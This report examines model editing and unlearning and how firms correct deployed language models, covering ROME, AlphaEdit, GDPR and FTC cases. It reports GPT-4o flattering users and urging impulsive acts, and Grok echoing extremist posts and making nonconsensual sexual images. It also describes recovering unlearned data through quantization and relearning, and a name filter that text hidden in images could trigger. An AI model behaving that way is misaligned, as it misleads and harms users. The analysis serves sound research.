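Measuring locality and portability requires knowing which answers an edit should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that this is often unclear even in principle. Suppose an operator teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else, and the new fact does not settle which. Philosophers have worked on this problem, known as belief revision, for decades without agreeing on a solution.

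Locality tests can penalize a sound inference even when the edit is an ordinary correction. After the edit that makes Rishi Sunak Prime Minister, a model passes the test by still naming Jeremy Hunt as Chancellor. But new prime ministers often appoint new chancellors, so it would be reasonable for the edit to lower the probability the model gives Hunt, and the model might then fail the test.

Many consequences of an edit are only probable. If an edit adds the fact that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the model's probability that the species is venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much. The right change also depends on the model's prior beliefs, which editing tests do not check. Test writers therefore stick to the easy cases, which are consequences with one definite answer, such as the name of a spouse.

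To get around the problem, the paper's experiment used an invented world in which the right answers could be calculated. The researchers generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people and things, with built-in tendencies, such as certain schools producing many architects. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on this text, then edited it by fine-tuning with a rank-one adapter. They used a statistical model built from counts of the same statements to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after each edit.

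Every edit took, and facts about other people hardly changed. The trouble was with facts about the same person. In cases where a new school should have changed the person's most likely occupation, the model's accuracy on the occupation fell from 97% to 1%, because it went on giving the old one. It also failed to accept that the sentence it had just learned "is true", much like the larger models that Liu and colleagues tested. (A model this small had not properly learned what "true", "and" or "not" mean in the first place, so a larger one might do better.)

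Retrieved text has the same gap, though the model can reason from it when answering a question. Full retraining on current text would cover many of the consequences, because people will have written about them.

### Whether edits survive later training

An operator who edits a model will often want to fine-tune it later for another purpose. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested what happens to the edits. They replaced 50 facts that a model knew confidently with false answers, then fine-tuned the edited model on unrelated material. They removed every fine-tuning text that shared a significant word with the edited facts, so that the new training could not contradict the edits. For comparison, they tracked 100 other facts that the model had learned in pretraining.

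For Llama 3 8B, the later training used up to 100,000 questions and instructions, each with a good answer. MALMEN is a learned editor related to MEND.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Facts from pretraining kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

With ROME, the model lost nearly two-thirds of the edits during later, unrelated fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang report that editing alone cut the share of pretrained facts the model still got right from 100% to about 80%, and that fine-tuning then changed it little. The drop from editing is large for a handful of edits, although fine-tuning without any edits lowered the share to a similar level.

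Losing an edit does not restore the model's old answer. In a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, researchers used ROME to change the answer for who developed Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The edited model gave Apple a probability of 99%, compared with the 26% it had originally given Microsoft. After two passes through the unrelated text, its most likely answer was Intel. An operator who loses a correction could therefore end up with a new mistake instead of the original one.

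Wen and Zhang suspect that edited facts are fragile because the model learns them from one wording and stores them in one place, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many forms and spreads it over many layers. Freezing the edited layers during later training helped. When they trained only the layers after the fortieth of GPT-2 XL's 48, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained pretrained ones. But freezing layers slows the new training and limits what the model can learn from it, and it stops working once edits occupy most of the layers. The study tested only 50 edited facts per model and did not include AlphaEdit.

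### Results in favour of newer methods

Some edited models keep their general abilities. Ren and colleagues tested the reasoning model on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems before and after editing. It averaged 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, the average fell to 50.7% after ten edits and to zero after 100. On three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, AlphaEdit lowered the model's average from 54.2% to 52.9%, mostly because its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 29% to 25%.

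MEMIT's collapse before the thousandth edit may not be inevitable either. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits by adding them to the knowledge that each new edit must preserve, and Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT the same protection. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B still gave the new answer for 98% of them. Liu and colleagues made the edits in 20 batches, whereas Ren and colleagues changed the weights separately for each fact, so batching may explain part of the difference. Operators should probably save corrections up and apply them together when they can.

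The other methods built for large numbers of edits also report good results, each with something important left untested.

| Method | Model | Edits | What held up | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100 | Mathematics | Portability was 8% |
| MEMIT with earlier edits protected | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98% of edits | The model mostly ignored "not" |
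| Tuned fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-72B | 100,000 | 99.8% of edits, most general ability | No locality test |
| UltraEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2 million | 83% of edits | General ability unchecked beyond 20,000 |

These results are good evidence that an operator can make thousands of edits without wrecking a model. They are much weaker evidence that the edits leave the model's other facts unchanged, because a model can keep its mathematical ability while many of its answers about people and places change.

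### The cost of checking and redoing edits

An operator has to check for such changes before releasing an edited model. Suppose the operator asks an 8-billion-weight model 10,000 questions, using 500 tokens per exchange, and has a 72-billion-weight model grade the answers. Answering takes 8 × 10^16 operations and grading takes 7.2 × 10^17, for a total of 8 × 10^17, or about as much computation as 4,000 ROME edits. At the rates used earlier for a full retrain, this costs about $1.30, and perhaps several times that in practice, because answering questions uses chips less efficiently than training does.

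Checking therefore multiplies the computing cost of a single edit thousands of times, but the total is still far below the $1.2 million or more it would cost to retrain a model of that size. Checking after each of 1,000 edits would cost $1,300. Checking once after a whole batch costs less, but if something has gone wrong, the operator has to find out which edit caused it.

A test of this size can also miss many damaged facts. If 10,000 randomly chosen questions reveal no damage, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 facts in 10,000 have changed. In a model that stores 100 million facts, up to about 30,000 could still be damaged. More questions would narrow the range, but someone has to write them and check the reference answers.

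The staff time needed to check an edit is a larger expense than the edit itself. An edit might take 14 seconds, but if a hospital pharmacist then had to read 500 of the model's answers about drugs, at two minutes each, the check would take nearly 17 hours.

Edits also have to be repeated. If an operator made 1,000 ROME edits, then fine-tuned the model and lost the same share as Wen and Zhang did, they would have to find and redo about 630 of them. At 14 seconds each, that would take about two and a half hours of chip time. The operator would also have to repeat the preparation, because fine-tuning changes the internal values the editing program uses, and then test the model again. Moving to a new base model means redoing all 1,000 edits. Making the edits after fine-tuning avoids some of this work until the next round of fine-tuning.

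Published comparisons do not yet count these expenses. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* noted in 2024 that no known work had given competing editing methods equal computation. The timings that Ren and colleagues have since published do not include testing.

A fair comparison would count the tests that every remedy needs. Like editing, fine-tuning can damage unrelated answers, so it needs much the same tests. A full retrain needs more, because the whole model is new. Retrieval needs tests of whether the system finds the right text and whether the model follows it, but questions that retrieve no stored text need no new tests, because the model is unchanged. To redo edits on a new model, an operator has to keep a written list of every correction, and that list is most of what a retrieval system needs.

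## What firms do when a deployed model is wrong

Developers publish little about how they correct deployed models. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI and xAI changed a model's instructions, filtered its output, restricted who could use it, or went back to an earlier version. Neither company reported editing a model's weights in these cases.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the order of events:

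1. The company watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should.
2. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. This quickly reduced the worst effects.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

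A rollback like this needs no training, since the developer still has the old weights, but it undoes the whole update. To remove the flattery this way, OpenAI also had to give up changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data.

The standard editing methods would have been hard to apply. ROME and its successors compute a key from the name of a subject, but flattery can occur in a conversation about any subject. There was also no single false association to overwrite. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model too flattering. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

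The update had also done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. A lasting correction could go into the next update, so for a company like this the realistic alternative to an edit is a round of post-training it already plans to run, not a full retrain.

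### The names ChatGPT would not say

A rollback helps only if an earlier version was free of the fault. OpenAI needed a different fix for ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave the company 28 days. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

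The filter was so crude that by mid-2023 ChatGPT stopped responding whenever Hood's name came up, in any context. In late 2024, users found that it did the same for Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer. Turley, a law professor, had written in 2023 about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal about him and citing a nonexistent newspaper article. He said that OpenAI had never contacted him about it.

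OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name "David Mayer". The company lifted the block about a week after someone raised the matter on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names on the list stayed blocked.

By the standards that researchers apply to weight edits, this filter had very poor locality. It blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones, and it would have stopped a teacher from sorting a class list that included a David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that it could also be used against users, because putting the name in faint type inside an image would end a conversation. The filter covered only ChatGPT. Developers using OpenAI's API could still get answers about all these people, so the models could evidently still produce them.

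OpenAI did not explain why it chose a filter, but a filter has one thing an edit lacks, which is certainty about the exact words it blocks. Suppose an edit held for 96% of rephrased questions, as ROME's did in GPT-2 XL. If 10,000 people asked about Hood in their own words, 400 of them might still read that he was a criminal. A company facing a defamation suit would probably rather have ChatGPT say nothing. (The certainty doesn't extend beyond the name, since an answer can describe a mayor without naming him.)

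### Grok's instructions

xAI has mostly corrected its chatbot, Grok, by changing the instructions and software around the model. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI's explanation was that somebody had altered the bot's instructions without authorisation early on 14 May. The company reversed the change, published the instructions, and promised a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

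In July the bot praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code change outside the language model and removed it. The company said the change had been live for 16 hours and had led the bot to echo extremist posts by X users. Some days later xAI had to adjust the instructions of a newer model, Grok 4, because it searched the web when asked for its surname and answered with a meme about the July posts. Changing the model's weights could not have removed that meme from the web.

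A weight edit would have been the wrong remedy for most of these failures, since the immediate cause lay in the instructions or the code. In the third case, however, people used Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and the fault was that the system could and would produce them. xAI first limited image generation to paying customers (*SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business*, 2026). In mid-January X announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, which also applied to paying users. These measures restrict what users can get out of the system. They did not end the company's legal trouble, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has told investors that such inquiries could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred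 in the past" (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery*, 2026).

### Evidence of demand for editing

Thomson Reuters made rank-one changes to its legal model that come close to a weight edit. However, it made them before release to change a behaviour, rather than to correct a factual error in a model lawyers were already using.

Other companies may edit weights without telling anyone. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not given enough detail in its release notes about what it had changed. An outsider who sees a corrected answer can't tell whether it came from an edit, a filter or new training. So the lack of reported cases is only moderate evidence that editing is rare in production.

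Investors expect customers to pay for model repairs, though their funding is not evidence that the repairs work. Hirundo, an Israeli start-up that sells a way to remove unwanted data and behaviour from trained models, raised $8 million in 2025. Goodfire, an American company that builds tools for inspecting and altering the internal workings of models, raised $50 million in April of that year.

### The European right to a correction

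Law, more than cost, pushes firms to correct the model's weights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, people can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them and, on certain grounds, to erase their data. The company normally has one month to act on a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. The next model could take six to eleven months on the release pattern worked out earlier, which is too long to wait.

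noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested the first of these rights against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but only by blocking everything about them, which is much what the name filter did to Hood. Cleaner training data might not have helped, since models tend to invent rarely mentioned birthdays, but a sentence of retrieved text with the right date probably would have.

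noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, went to the Norwegian authority. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. It mixed this with correct details, including his home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune it. Retrieved text had already corrected the answer, and the argument was about whether a corrected answer is enough.

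Whether a firm must correct the model itself when it is wrong about someone, or can just filter its output, depends on whether the model's weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they do not, because a language model stores no text about anyone, only numbers that shape its output. On that view, people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs, and a filter can satisfy them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this model by model. If a developer used data unlawfully, they can fine it, order it to erase part of the data set, or,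 if nothing milder is possible and the measure is proportionate, order it to erase the model.

Companies' promises about deletion tend to apply to future training. Anthropic told users in an email that if they deleted a chat, "we'll exclude your data from future model training", MediaPost reports. A model that had already learned from the chat would keep what it had learned until a successor replaced it. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also covers people who have no chat to delete because they never signed up, but whose personal data may be in the training text.

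A demand for erasure is harder to meet than one for correction, because a filter, an instruction or a retrieved sentence can correct what the system tells people but leaves the information in the weights. Techdirt infers in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that OpenAI met one deletion request by adding the name to its blocklist.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators by repeatedly ordering companies to destroy algorithms they built with data they should not have had. Andrews discusses two of these orders, against Cambridge Analytica and Ring, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean*.

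| Company | Year | Data at issue | What the FTC ordered it to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook profiles collected by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Users' photos, used for face recognition | The face-recognition models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Children's data collected without parents' consent | The data and algorithms derived from it |
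| Ring | 2023 | Customers' home videos | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |

None of these was a large language model. Losing a face-recognition model is a nuisance for a photo app, but a developer that lost its frontier model would lose a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars and be without its main product until it trained another. A regulator that must consider proportionality would hesitate to order this. If developers could remove one person's data cheaply and reliably, the regulator could order that instead.

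The largest bill so far came from a copyright case that left the models unchanged. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work for some 500,000 works, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. According to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's landmark copyright settlement* (2025), it must also destroy the two libraries and any copies made from them within 30 days of final judgment, or once its duty to preserve evidence ends, and certify in writing that it has done so. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic to pay $1.5B over pirated books in Claude AI training* found no indication that the court would make the company delete or retrain a model. This is because the judge, William Alsup, had earlier ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Authors can still sue over what the models write,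 Ropes & Gray notes.

The payment is about nine times the $160 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic could have retrained a model without the books for much less than it paid, but retraining would not have undone the copying.

In a separate case, music publishers objected to Anthropic's use of song lyrics. Here too the fix was to outputs. The company agreed to keep safeguards on what its models produce but resisted any limit on training, arguing that lyrics are all over the internet and would be complicated to exclude. In March 2025 the judge refused the publishers an injunction, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* describes. The law could still change. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company's October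 2026 filing, which states that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training modern AI models.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to give a developer the model it would have had without certain data, for less than the price of a retrain. Exact methods guarantee this. The best known, SISA, comes from Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, and it has to be in place before training starts:

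1. Divide the training data into separate shards and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed each shard to its model in slices, and save the weights after every slice.
3. Answer queries by combining the models' outputs, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for data to be erased, find the shard that holds it, go back to the weights saved before its slice, and train again from there without it.

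With ten shards of ten slices each, the developer has to repeat an average of 5.5 of the 100 slices for one request, which comes to $8.8 million on a $160 million run. But requests arrive in groups. If 100 of them fall at random across the data, nearly every shard has one in an early slice, and the developer has to repeat about 94% of the training. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the text, and every query has to go through all ten models. These are serious drawbacks for a language model, whose abilities depend on learning from as much text as possible.

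Most work on language models therefore uses approximate methods, which change a finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. The simplest runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, while gradient ascent raises it, so the model becomes less likely to produce, say, a home address. Nothing limits how far the loss can rise, and pushing it too far ruins the model. A common remedy is to minimise

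−L_forget + λ L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the text to be removed, L_retain is the loss on text the model should still handle well, and λ sets how much the second counts.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, treat editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem with different targets. An edit pushes the model towards a new answer, while unlearning pushes it towards a neutral one. They compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models with between 1 and 123 billion weights, using up to 10,000 training samples. The facts came from hierarchies that ran from broad concepts down to single instances. Edits often spread too far and altered related facts, especially when they targeted a broad concept. Unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target, but it did less harm to the models' other abilities.

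When the goal is to erase a fact, an edit that fails to spread to related facts is the worse fault. A model that no longer gives a woman's address may still name the school across the road from her house. But Luo and colleagues trained their models to replace each old fact with a new one, which they consider closer to how people update knowledge, so their results apply more to correction than to erasure.

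### Getting the information back

Researchers have usually been able to recover much of what such methods remove. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then looked for the old answers in the model's middle layers and asked rephrased questions. When allowed a small number of guesses, they recovered the deleted fact up to 38% of the time.

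Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter test. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the facts in the test could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining, the information must still have been in the weights.

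Unlearned knowledge can even return by accident. People who download a model often compress it by rounding each weight to one of a few values. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models that had unlearned some text through methods meant to preserve their other abilities. The models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. If the permitted values are 0.5 and 0.6, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.54 rounds to 0.5, just as it would have before unlearning.

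This matters more when people outside the company have the weights. Users of a closed model can't inspect its layers or round its weights, so a suppressed answer may be effectively gone for them unless the company offers fine-tuning. Anyone can run these attacks on an open model, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An 88% recovery rate is far too high to count as insignificant under the European Data Protection Board's test.

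A more robust method gives up most of the saving. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppress the unwanted knowledge, then partly scramble the weights of a copy and train it to imitate the suppressed model. The copy regains the abilities that the suppressed model still displays, but retains much less of the unwanted knowledge. In small models, this resisted relearning about as well as a full retrain on filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much computation. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, if a full retrain costs $1.2 million, this method would cost $720,000 to $960,000.
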